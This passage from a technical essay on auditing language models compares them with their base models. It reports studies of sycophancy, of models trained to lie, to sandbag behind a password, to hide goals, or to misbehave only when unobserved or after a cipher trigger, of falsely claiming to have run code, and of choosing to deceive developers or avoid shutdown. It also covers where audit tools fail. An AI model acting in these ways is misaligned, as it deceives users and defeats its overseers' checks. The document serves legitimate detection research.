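In Nakkiran and colleagues' tests, base models were well calibrated when they answered maths problems directly, but underconfident when they reasoned step by step first. After step-by-step reasoning, their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest majority of answers or less.

Suppose 60 per cent of a base model's attempts at each problem reach the right answer and the rest are spread over many wrong ones. The most common answer is then always correct, but the model's confidence in it is only 0.6, which is 40 points below its accuracy. If reinforcement learning raises the share of correct attempts to 95 per cent, the gap shrinks to 5 points. A reasoning model can therefore be better calibrated than its base model, and in such cases an auditor who adjusted its confidence to match the base model's would make its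 calibration worse.

This prediction comes from the arithmetic and still needs a direct test in which both models write out their reasoning on the same problems. It won't hold everywhere. In Nakkiran and colleagues' results, post-trained models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on school maths but overconfident on competition problems.

Developers can also train for calibration directly. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with two rewards, one for correct answers and one that encourages agreement between repeated answers only when they are correct. If such training succeeds, the base model is no longer the better reference for confidence.

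Calibration can also worsen in long texts. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares the uncertainty of a model's own writing with its loss on real text, which should be equal. It cites an earlier finding that the two match at first, but that the uncertainty rises above the loss as the model generates more text. Errors accumulate because the model is trained to continue real text but has to continue its own when it generates. Good calibration on one-sentence answers is therefore little evidence of good calibration on whole essays.

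### Running the check

Checking whether any of the label-free corrections worked requires known answers, because accuracy can't be measured without them. But a few are enough to detect severe overconfidence. If 70 per cent of 50 marked answers are correct, the 95 per cent interval for accuracy extends about 13 points either way, so an average confidence of 0.95 would clearly be too high.

1. Collect questions of the kind the model will face in use, and mark at least some of the answers.
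2. Choose one measure of confidence that works for both models. Put a few solved examples in the base model's prompt so that it answers in the right format; Nakkiran and colleagues used five.
3. Measure the base model's own ECE on these questions. If it is high, look for another reference.
4. Score any intermediate checkpoints to find the stage at which calibration deteriorated.
5. If there are enough marked answers, fit a temperature on some of them and test it on the rest. Otherwise, try DACA or SupportCal for multiple-choice questions and BaseCal for short written answers, with CAPE as a comparison for multiple choice.
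6. Report the Brier score and the number of answers in each confidence group along with the ECE, and read the wrong answers that had the highest confidence.

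## Honesty checks: what the base model adds and what it cannot show

Suppose an assistant says that a medicine has no side effects, and the base model gives that statement a far lower likelihood than its denial. It is tempting to conclude that the assistant is lying. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, define a lie as a statement that the model generating it believes to be false. The definition requires no intent to deceive, and it excludes genuine mistakes. The log-ratio shows only that post-training made the statement more likely, and there are at least four explanations for that:

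- **Lie:** the model has the correct information but says something else.
- **Corrected error:** the base model repeats a popular misconception, and post-training replaced it with the truth.
- **New knowledge:** post-training taught the model something it had not learned before.
- **Change of style:** the base model would make the same claim in other words.

Each pair of explanations predicts a different result on at least one test:

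| Explanations | Test | Expected results |
|---|---|---|
| Lie or corrected error | Check the claim against an independent source, then ask the model again in neutral contexts | A corrected error is true and the model repeats it; the model contradicts a lie |
| Lie or new knowledge | Ask in neutral contexts, including questions that depend on the claim | The model uses new knowledge consistently; it contradicts a lie |
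| Lie or change of style | Score the claim and its denial under the base model in matched wording | With a lie, the base model usually prefers the denial; with a change of style, it prefers the claim |
| Corrected error or new knowledge | Prompt the base model with the opening of an expert reference work | It can produce the truth behind a corrected error, but not new knowledge |
| Corrected error or change of style | Score the claim and the popular misconception in matched wording | The base model prefers the misconception if post-training corrected an error, and the claim if only the style changed |
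| New knowledge or change of style | Score the claim and several alternatives in matched wording | The base model has no stable preference before it learns a fact; with a change of style, it prefers the claim |

Post-training can also teach a model falsehoods. A model that has thoroughly learned a falsehood will repeat it in every context, which makes it wrong but not dishonest under this definition. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving found that even existing models trained to lie often fail to meet the requirement that the model believe the opposite of what it says. They built 13 reasoning models and verified the models' hidden beliefs using their written reasoning.

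### Why a likelihood is not a belief

A base model continues documents, and documents have different kinds of authors. Its probability for a claim is in effect an average over the authors who might have written the context:

P(claim | context) = Σₐ P(author a | context) × P(claim | author a, context)

Suppose a question appears equally often in reference works, which answer it correctly 95 per cent of the time, and in forum posts, which do so 20 per cent of the time. A base model that matches these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20, or 0.575. If slang in the question raises the chance that it comes from a forum post to 90 per cent, the probability falls to 0.275, even though the model's information about the subject and its estimate of how often each kind of source is right are unchanged.

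*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured such shifts in 13 checkpoints. It compared the probabilities of the option letters in multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence in favour of one option. Every base model gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. But the sentence "One of the listed options is B" also raised the probability of B, although it adds no information, since the options are already in the prompt. This mention had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement. The control therefore suggests that much of the shift in log-odds is priming, although Yao and colleagues describe it as a shift in the model's belief.

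### Recovering a usable signal

Defenders of base-model evidence can reply that an auditor can control the implied author. If the prompt starts with five other questions and their correct answers, the forum becomes an unlikely source. In the example with equal shares, a reference work would get all five right with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, and a forum with probability 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003. The model should then assign almost all its probability to the reference work, which raises the probability of a correct answer to the next question from 0.575 to about 0.95. Five wrong answers would have the opposite effect and make the misconception more likely.

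To control for wording, the auditor can use matched paraphrases, as in the search for suppressed facts, and average the difference between the claim and its denial:

margin = average over paraphrases of [log P(claim) − log P(denial)]

If the margin has the same sign for nearly every paraphrase and in several contexts, the preference probably doesn't come from one phrase. If the sign keeps changing, the base model provides no usable evidence about the claim.

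The tests in the previous section that found base models well calibrated support this reply, because they also used solved examples and grouped answers by meaning. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. They asked pretrained Llama 3.1 70B to label answers from TruthfulQA as true or false. With an instruction but no labelled examples, the model was right about 60 per cent of the time. After fine-tuning on correct labels for other questions, it reached 92.0 per cent. Some of that gain could have come from the labels themselves, but the model did almost as well when it had to produce the labels itself.

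These results show that a base model can separate true from false statements much better than its raw likelihoods suggest. An auditor can therefore conclude that the information was available before post-training. The evidence is weaker for subjects where the pretraining text itself is slanted, as the tests of statements sensitive to the Chinese government showed.

### Unsupervised elicitation

Wen and colleagues' method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for the set of labels that makes most sense to the pretrained model as a whole. It scores a set of labelled claims D as follows:

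U(D) = α × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled claims) − I(D)

Here yᵢ is the label of claim xᵢ, I(D) is the number of contradictions between labels, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is high if the model can predict each label from the others. The search works like this:

1. Label eight claims at random.
2. Pick another claim and give it the label that the model finds most likely, given the labels so far.
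3. Resolve contradictions, such as two different answers to one question that both have the label "true".
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.
5. Fine-tune the pretrained model on the finished labels.

Rules of logic alone can't determine which claims are true. Wen and colleagues give an example with four claims, including one that honesty is more harmless than lying and one that says the reverse. The rules require one of these two to be true and the other false, but don't determine which. The pretrained model gives "true" a higher probability for the first once the other labels mark similar claims as true.

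On TruthfulQA, the model fine-tuned on its own ICM labels reached 90.9 per cent accuracy, only slightly below the result with correct labels. Labels from GPT-4o, a post-trained model, gave 81.9 per cent. ICM did no better than chance when the researchers defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, because nothing in pretraining connects the two ideas. An auditor can therefore use ICM to find out which claims the base model treats as true, but not to check whether a reply follows a private rule that the developer invented.

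It is less clear how much the method needs a base model. The formula works with any model that outputs probabilities, but all the main experiments used pretrained ones. Wen and colleagues also prompted chat models and got worse results, but they didn't run the ICM search on those models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to prefer the base model. It treats such methods as a search for the simplest explanation under a prior (a distribution chosen in advance), and argues that the best prior is the one closest to the distribution that generated the data. A pretrained model is the best available approximation of that distribution.

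Running ICM on the base model is also more practical for an audit because post-training may have taught the model to defend a falsehood consistently. The falsehood may then fit well with the post-trained model's other labels, and ICM could mark it as true. The base model has not had that training. This is an inference from how the score works. An easy test would be to run the search on both the base and post-trained checkpoints of a model organism with a planted falsehood.

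### Inherited or introduced?

To find out where a dishonest or sycophantic tendency came from, the auditor can run the same test on every available checkpoint and compare each stage with the next. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured how often models abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. For SmolLM3, a small open model, the rate fell from 65.9 per cent in the base model to 24.5 per cent after midtraining, rose to 53.4 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, and was 42.6 per cent in the final model. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would suggest that post-training weakened an inherited tendency, and would miss the increase during supervised fine-tuning.

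A change in the model's confidence can also look like a change in sycophancy. Yao and colleagues therefore measure two quantities. The gap is the log-probability of the model's own answer minus that of the suggested answer. The push is how much a suggestion reduces the gap. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 0.60 and the suggested one 0.20, a gap of 1.10 nats, while the post-trained model gives them 0.97 and 0.01, a gap of 4.57 nats. A push of 2 nats reduces both gaps equally but changes only the base model's answer.

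By this measure, sycophancy towards a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining, while giving in to a user's objection during a conversation comes mostly from post-training. In ten comparisons between suggestions, such as one from a professor against one from an unreliable stranger, base models and the released models built from them agreed on which suggestion had the larger effect in 196 of 200 cases. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that the researchers could test gave up at most a fifth of their correct answers at almost every level of certainty. The released models gave up more than half of the answers they held with low certainty, and between 6 and 52 per cent of those they were most certain of.

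The post-training stage responsible for the tendency to give in varied between models. In the Tülu 3 models, which start from the Llama 3.1 base, supervised fine-tuning produced the strongest tendency and DPO reduced it. In OLMo 2, the tendency grew at every stage. These results are for multiple-choice answers without written reasoning, mostly from models with seven or eight billion parameters.

Yang and colleagues tested three open model families on longer answers. SycEval counts correct answers that the model abandons after a user's rebuttals. The opinion test counts agreement with views that users state about themselves, and 50 per cent would be neutral. ELEPHANT measures flattery and reluctance to challenge the user in personal advice. All figures are percentages:

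| Test and model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval, Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval, Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions, Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
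| ELEPHANT, SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT, Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT, Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

The paper concludes that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy, because the SFT checkpoints had at least 92 per cent of the preference-trained models' scores. But those scores include any sycophancy the base model already showed. On the opinion test, Tülu 3 had 92 per cent of its later score after SFT, but only 64 per cent of the increase over the base model. For Olmo 3, more than half of the increase came from the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The conclusion is strongest for ELEPHANT, where almost all of the increase occurred by the end of SFT.

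Preference training may also have had an indirect influence through the SFT data. Other companies' models wrote much of that data, and those models had been through preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence.

The kind of objection explains much of the apparent contradiction between the base models' high SycEval scores and Yao and colleagues' finding that base models mostly keep their answers. In SycEval, the user argues for another answer, with rebuttals that escalate to justifications and citations. Yao and colleagues found that the Llama 3.1 base model switched on about half the questions when the user named an alternative, close to its 59.0 per cent on SycEval. Base models also produced many malformed answers in Yang and colleagues' tests, so their scores are less certain than the other models'.

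Two checkpoints can also have similar averages but behave differently, because each may give in on 40 per cent of questions but on different ones. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), which covers 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, therefore examines how well an earlier checkpoint predicts the effect of pressure on each item in the final model. An auditor can do the same on a small scale by counting the questions on which both checkpoints gave in and comparing that number with the overlap expected by chance.

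Once the auditor has located the stage, finding the cause requires changing the training data and training again, as Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* did for OLMo 2 7B. The SFT checkpoint refused harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a request for false information about a competitor in no more than 50 words, but the DPO checkpoint often complied. The researchers measured how the two checkpoints' responses differed in the SFT model's activations, then looked for preference pairs with a similar difference. In many of the closest matches, the preferred response complied and the rejected one refused. Removing 30,000 of the 378,000 pairs and repeating DPO reduced the behaviour by 63 per cent, and swapping the preferred and rejected responses in such pairs reduced it by 78 per cent. This test is mainly useful to developers, because few auditors can repeat a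 training stage.

### How text about AI shapes the base model

Text other than instruction data can also shape how a base model behaves as an assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI systems. The first used ordinary web text, and the second used the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two used the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of invented documents, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other in high-stakes situations. The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

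| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The models differed only in their training text, so this is causal evidence that such text affects a base model's choices. The evidence is stronger for good examples than for bad ones. The results in the first column partly measure how well the model learned its documents, because thousands of them described situations like each question. On the other questions, the good examples had an equally large effect and the bad ones had none.

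All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, and the one trained on examples of well-behaved AI did so 9 per cent of the time. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AI was less misaligned after this process than the one trained on ordinary text, so we can't assume that a base model's score still holds after post-training.

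An auditor who compared the model trained on good examples with its base model would find little change in misaligned choices, and might wrongly credit pretraining on ordinary text. Most of the benefit also appeared when the researchers added the documents only in midtraining, the last tenth of base-model training, which is another reason to score a checkpoint from before midtraining.

### Methods that need no base model

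Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the audited model itself believes, so the most direct evidence of a lie is a contradiction between the model's answers. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) is a large set of questions designed to measure honesty separately from accuracy. Larger models were more accurate on it but no more honest.

Wang and colleagues included MASK in a comparison of honesty methods on five kinds of dishonest behaviour. Their other tests used:

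- Claude Sonnet 3.7, which answered some multiple-choice questions correctly but gave wrong answers when the user seemed to want to cause harm
- a model trained to solve maths problems well only when the prompt contained a password
- a model trained to follow encrypted instructions and deny knowing about them
- a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models and conceal this goal

The researchers did not allow any method to use labelled examples from these tests. Without intervention, the models answered honestly 27 per cent of the time on average. Fine-tuning on honest replies to unrelated prompts that encouraged deception raised this to 52 per cent, and adding an honesty prompt raised it to 65 per cent. Fine-tuning on code, ordinary instructions or web text had a clearly smaller effect, which suggests that the content of the honesty data mattered. For the model with the concealed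 goal, asking each question four times with an honesty prompt was about as likely to produce an honest answer as asking the fine-tuned model once, but the auditor then needs a way to tell which of the four answers is honest.

The researchers tested for lies by showing each model a transcript of its own answer and asking whether it contained false statements. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer, so guessing scores 0.5. The question alone scored 0.82, and honesty fine-tuning combined with a prompt raised the score to 0.88. Asking a follow-up question in the same conversation worked less well than quoting the transcript. Training a model to lie therefore did not reliably train it to defend the lie elsewhere, although Wang and colleagues note that they did not try hard to build models that would.

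Probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, did worse. One trained on instructed lies and tested on role-play scored 0.70 on Claude Haiku 3.5, while an earlier study reported 0.96 for a similar probe on Llama 3.3 70B. Probes also transferred poorly to the model with the concealed goal. Steering the models' activations towards honesty gave an AUROC of only 0.54 for lie detection. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in AuditBench it reduced the investigator's success rate from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent. A later Anthropic study found that fine-tuned lie detectors sometimes barely beat prompted ones, and that larger prompted models often beat both.

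These scores depend on the researchers being right about what the models believed, which is most doubtful for the password model. When the researchers had this model write the user's next message, it called a wrong solution wrong 77 per cent of the time, but it also called a correct solution wrong 40 per cent of the time. An auditor who asks a model to judge its own answers should always include some correct ones.

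None of the methods in the comparison scores an answer under the base model, so we don't know whether base-model likelihoods would detect more of these lies. The likelihoods would be little help with the encrypted instructions or the concealed goal, which the models learned about only in later training. For facts common in the pretraining text, the base model can show that the correct answer was available before post-training, which a contradiction in the audited model's answers can't establish.

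### From a suspicious answer to a verdict

In an invented case, an online pharmacy has trained a public chat model on its own data, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by DPO. When a customer with a cold asks for advice, the assistant replies that antibiotics will shorten the illness. The auditor has the base model, the original chat model and both of the pharmacy's checkpoints.

To check whether post-training changed only the style of the answer, the auditor writes five paraphrases of the claim and five matching denials, and puts solved examples from other areas of medicine in the base model's prompt. The base model's margin averages −2.1 nats, which means it assigns the denial about eight times the probability of the claim, and the margin is negative for every paraphrase. The pharmacy's final model has a margin of +1.8, so the content of the answer has changed as well.

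**Is the claim true?** The claim is false because colds are viral infections and antibiotics do not act on viruses. This rules out a corrected error or new knowledge as the explanation. The pharmacy may still have trained the model to treat the falsehood as true.

**Does the model contradict itself?** The auditor samples 50 answers in each of several contexts:

| Context | Result |
|---|---|
| Sales conversation | 41 of 50 recommend antibiotics for a cold |
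| Medical exam question without the pharmacy's system prompt | 1 of 50 says that antibiotics help |
| New conversation that quotes the false reply | 46 of 50 call it false |
| New conversation that quotes a correct reply | 3 of 50 call it false |

The model reliably gives the correct information outside sales conversations and classifies its own reply as false. The reply is a lie by Wang and colleagues' definition, whether or not the model has anything like an intention to deceive.

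Of 50 replies, 43 recommend antibiotics when the customer says they want them, and 39 do when the customer doubts that they help. Sycophancy therefore explains little of the behaviour.

To find where the behaviour came from, the auditor repeats the sales conversation on the earlier checkpoints, giving the chat models the same system prompt and the base model a few sample dialogues. The base model recommends antibiotics in 5 of 50 replies, the original chat model in 2, and the pharmacy's SFT checkpoint in 4. The original chat model received the same system prompt, so the prompt alone can't be the cause. The behaviour appeared during the pharmacy's DPO.

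The auditor can now report that the pharmacy's preference training led the assistant to tell customers that antibiotics shorten a cold, although it identifies the claim as false in other contexts. To identify the responsible data, the pharmacy would have to remove the suspected preference pairs and repeat DPO. If the model had also said in 40 of 50 exam answers that antibiotics help, the auditor would instead report that the pharmacy had taught it a falsehood. Customers would be no safer in that case, but the auditor would not expect prompting the model to be honest to fix the problem.

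## Which checks survive when the base model is missing

Many auditors lack the base model, because the developer never released it or because they can reach the assistant only through a commercial interface. Some checks are then impossible, while others work with a substitute or with the audited model alone. In the table, "tested" means researchers have run the check with this kind of reference, and "reasoned" means the check's place in the table follows from a definition or an argument.

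| Reference needed | Check | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exact base model | Distance from the base model | Reasoned |
| Exact base model | Whether pretraining or post-training produced a behaviour | Tested on open checkpoints |
| Exact base model | Whether post-training suppressed a fact | Reasoned |
| Model from just before reinforcement learning | Implicit reward | Reasoned |
| Pre-finetuning checkpoint | Diff Mining and logit diff amplification | Tested on model organisms |
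| Pre-finetuning checkpoint | SVD rank truncation | Tested on AuditBench |
| Pre-finetuning checkpoint | What unlearning removed | Tested on three models |
| Pre-finetuning checkpoint | Comparing gains from one demonstration to detect sandbagging | Reasoned |
| Any comparable model | Correcting overconfidence | Tested on GPT-4o |
| Any comparable model | Internal features that the other model lacks | Tested on two pairs |
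| Any comparable model | Limited-parameter fine-tuning with a control model | Tested on one behaviour |
| None | Contradictions between answers | Tested on five kinds of dishonesty |
| None | Fitting a temperature to known answers | Tested on several datasets |
| None | Sampling raw text and user messages | Tested on AuditBench |
| None | Limited-parameter fine-tuning with control behaviours | Tested on two public models |
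| None | Decoding against a safety-prompted reference | Tested on AuditBench |

### Checks that need an exact ancestor

Suppose an auditor replaces the missing base model with an unrelated one. The average log-ratio over the audited model's answers then has two parts:

average of log(P_post / P_other) = KL(post ‖ base) + average of log(P_base / P_other)

If the base model is missing, an auditor can measure the post-trained model's distance from another developer's model instead. This total combines the post-trained model's distance from its own base, which the auditor wants, with the effect of substituting a different model, which the auditor can't compute without the base. If the total is 90 nats, the true distance could be 12 nats, with the other 78 coming from differences between the two developers' pretraining. The total can also be smaller than the true distance, because another company's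 chat model may predict assistant-style answers better than the missing base model would.

The implicit reward has the same problem, because it is a multiple of the log-ratio against the model from just before reinforcement learning.

An auditor cannot determine whether a behaviour came from pretraining by testing a substitute, because the question is about the base model itself. For suppressed facts, the auditor can still show that the model has kept the knowledge, as Casademunt and colleagues did by fine-tuning for honesty, but cannot show which stage of training caused the suppression.

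Luo and colleagues could use a Gemma base model to correct GPT-4o's confidence because the Gemma model only had to estimate how hard the questions were.

### When the auditor has the pre-finetuning checkpoint

If someone has fine-tuned a public chat model, the auditor can answer most questions about the fine-tuning by comparing the two models, without the base model. Diff Mining can make this comparison without access to the weights, but it requires the models to share a tokenizer. Kocher and colleagues suggest that aligning tokens across different tokenizers might remove this requirement. The method could then compare unrelated models, but its results would also include differences from their pretraining.

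With both sets of weights, the auditor can also try SVD rank truncation, which *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* introduces. The method keeps only the strongest direction of the change in each weight matrix and adds it back to the original model. Ideally, the strongest direction contains the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones contain the training against confession. The researchers gave each truncated model 15 prompts that invite a confession, then passed the answers to an investigator, which had ten guesses.

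On AuditBench, the investigator succeeded in 85 to 98 per cent of runs on document-trained models but only 18 to 38 per cent on transcript-trained ones, no better than ordinary prompting. The difference fits the confession rates before the models were trained not to confess, which were 59 per cent for document-trained models and 10.5 per cent for transcript-trained ones. Removing that training can't produce a confession from a model that wouldn't have confessed without it. The investigator was GPT-5, while Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, so part of the advantage over their tools may come from the stronger investigator.

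AuditBench also suits this method because each model has a single hidden behaviour. On the model organism with 52 hidden biases, keeping one direction revealed none of them. Keeping two or three directions revealed three biases in up to ten guesses.

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) uses labelled examples of weight changes to train an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own changes. An auditor can use the trained add-on without the base model, but preparing the training examples requires it. In two proof-of-concept tests, models accurately described hidden behaviours and newly learned facts.

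### Asking both models questions

An auditor may be able to chat with the checkpoint but not see its probabilities. In *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, AI agents that could question two models did better than agents that could question only one when the change in behaviour was subtle. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), a language model that compared two models' outputs performed about as well as a method based on a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features.

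This kind of comparison can miss a behaviour that the auditor's prompts don't trigger. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, measured how serious the problem is. They made eight harmful fine-tunes of GPT models and five harmless ones. Some of the harmful models complied with dangerous requests only in a cipher, or only after a trigger. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 audited each model 20 times with different tools and gave it a risk score. An AUROC of 0.5 would mean guessing:

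| Tools | Detection at 1% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 0.563 |
| Standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% | 0.761 |
| Fine-tuning data | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| Both models, the data and harmful requests adapted to the attack | 47.7% | 0.865 |
| All tools | 56.2% | 0.811 |

Questioning both models was barely better than guessing. The fine-tuning data helped much more, because the agent could learn the cipher or find the trigger there and then use it. The best figure in the first column is less reliable than it looks, because only 100 of the audits in each row covered harmless models, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is a single false alarm. With no false alarms allowed, detection with all tools fell to 6.2 per cent, while the combination in the fourth row still detected 45.3 per cent.

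If a developer refuses to release an earlier model, the next thing to request is the post-training data. But Egler and colleagues fine-tuned on small, separate datasets, and a developer's full post-training data would be much harder to search.

### Comparing models with different architectures

Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) describes a crosscoder that can compare two models with different architectures or developers. An ordinary crosscoder tends to match a feature in one model to a feature in the other even when there is no real equivalent. The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder reserves one part of its dictionary for shared features and a separate part for the features specific to each model. To test whether a feature affects a model's answers, the researchers strengthen or suppress it as the model generates text.

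They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with a DeepSeek model. In Qwen, suppressing the feature for alignment with the Chinese government made the model willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. In gpt-oss, suppressing a feature for copyright refusals made the model attempt song lyrics, and strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The evidence for an American exceptionalism feature in Llama is weaker. Strengthening the feature changed the answers, but suppressing it had no notable effect, so it may contribute little to what Llama normally writes.

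The researchers found the Chinese feature in all five repetitions and the American feature in four. This shows the method is repeatable, but not how often a reported feature is a false alarm. One comparison can produce thousands of features, and only a small fraction may matter.

Anthropic's own results illustrate why such a comparison can't show where a feature came from. The researchers found the Chinese feature again in the DeepSeek model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, and treat this as a replication. But DeepSeek built that model on Qwen's 8B model, so the behaviour may have come from DeepSeek's training or may already have been in Qwen's weights. The latter is plausible, since Sanchez found that Qwen's 8B base model preferred the official line on many sensitive statements. Running the comparison against that base model would help to decide between the two explanations.

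A more practical use may be to compare a new release with the previous one. Anthropic gives the example of the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, which such a comparison might have caught. For an auditor without the base model, an earlier release is often the most closely related model available. Comparing the two releases shows what changed between them, but not what they have in common.

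### A safety-prompted reference

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at a 2026 ICML workshop, tests a substitute for the base model that requires no second set of weights. Its method, adversarial decoding, works much like logit diff amplification. When the base model is missing, the method uses a safety-prompted reference instead. The simplest such reference is the audited model itself, given a system prompt to behave safely.

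The paper reports that adversarial decoding matches SVD rank truncation on AuditBench and also works with the safety-prompted reference. This is the most direct evidence so far that an auditor can replace the reference in a logit comparison. But the replacement changes what the comparison measures. It finds whatever the safety prompt makes less likely, whether or not fine-tuning put it there. The table gives invented probabilities for three openings of a reply:

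| Opening of a reply | Audited model | True parent | Safety-prompted copy | Log-ratio, parent | Log-ratio, prompted copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice from fine-tuning | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 4.61 | 3.00 |
| Harmless-looking habit from fine-tuning | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0 |
| Swear word from pretraining | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0 | 3.00 |

Using the prompted copy reveals the harmful advice but misses the habit, because the prompt doesn't affect the habit. It could also miss behaviours such as AuditBench's flattery of Anthropic researchers, which a general request for safety may not suppress. It also wrongly flags the swear word, which fine-tuning didn't change. An auditor could use several prompts, each asking the model to avoid a different kind of behaviour, but would then be searching only for behaviours they had already thought of. The method also needs next-token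 scores, which a plain chat window doesn't provide.

### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

A model should learn a behaviour more easily if it already has a hidden tendency towards it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* turns this idea into a test:

1. Collect a few hundred examples of an assistant openly showing the suspected behaviour.
2. Fine-tune the audited model on them for about 100 steps, but update only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters.
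3. Have a language model score how strongly the behaviour appears in answers to new prompts.
4. Repeat with all trainable parameters and divide the first score by the second.
5. Do the same with a control.

A result near 1 means that the small update was almost as effective as the full one. If the fraction p is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, every model learns the behaviour.

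In the first test, five versions of Qwen3-8B misbehaved only when the system prompt suggested that nobody was reviewing the answers. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish them from controls that never misbehaved. Limited-parameter fine-tuning distinguished all five and usually worked best when p was between 3 and 10 per cent.

Whether the method works without the parent model depends on the control. For the seven AuditBench models, the control was Qwen3-14B, the chat model they were fine-tuned from. The separation was clearest when p was 10 to 20 per cent, even though the examples showed only related behaviours, such as dismissing internal safety checks for a model that opposed AI regulation. This is good evidence for an auditor who has the pre-finetuning checkpoint, but it doesn't test the method without that checkpoint.

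Two other tests still work without the base model. The first compares the model with unrelated models. Google's Gemma-3-27B sometimes expresses what looks like emotional distress after several turns of conversation. Updating 15 to 25 per cent of the parameters was enough to bring this out fully in Gemma, but not in Qwen3-32B or an Olmo model. The second test compares behaviours within the same model. Gemma learned to express distress with updates to 5 per cent of its parameters, but needed at least 25 per cent to learn to answer in Greek or mention birds in almost every sentence.

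The last test used no other model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code. When p was 5 per cent, the ratio was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs.

That result may also occur because inventing a result is easier to learn than insulting a user. To test this, the auditor can run all the behaviours on an unrelated model too. If that model also reaches about 0.6 for invented code results and 0 for insults, inventing results is easy for any model to learn. If it stays near 0 for both, a hidden tendency in the audited model is more likely.

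The study gives no miss or false-alarm rates. The method needs examples of the suspected behaviour and doesn't identify what triggers it. I would therefore use it to follow up a suspicion, not to declare a model free of hidden behaviours.

### Recovering the weights from several fine-tunes

Some attempts aim to rebuild the missing model instead of replacing it. The most precise of these applies to LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that adds a low-rank matrix (one that can change the weights in only a few directions) to each of the selected weight matrices. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, look for one parent matrix W and a low-rank change Mᵢ for each fine-tune so that every fine-tuned matrix is as close as possible to W + Mᵢ. Their method is called Spectral DeTuning:

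1. Start with the average of the fine-tuned matrices as the estimate of W.
2. Subtract this estimate from each fine-tuned matrix and keep the strongest directions of the difference as Mᵢ.
3. Subtract each Mᵢ from its fine-tuned matrix and average the results to get a new estimate of W.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

In a small example, the parent is a 3×3 matrix of zeros, and three fine-tunes each add 3 to a different diagonal entry. Their average has 1 in each diagonal entry, so its error is 1 in each. The first fine-tune differs from the average by 2, −1 and −1 along the diagonal. The strongest direction of that difference is the 2, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned matrix leaves 1 in the first entry. Averaging the three results gives 1/3 in each diagonal entry. Every further round divides the error by three.

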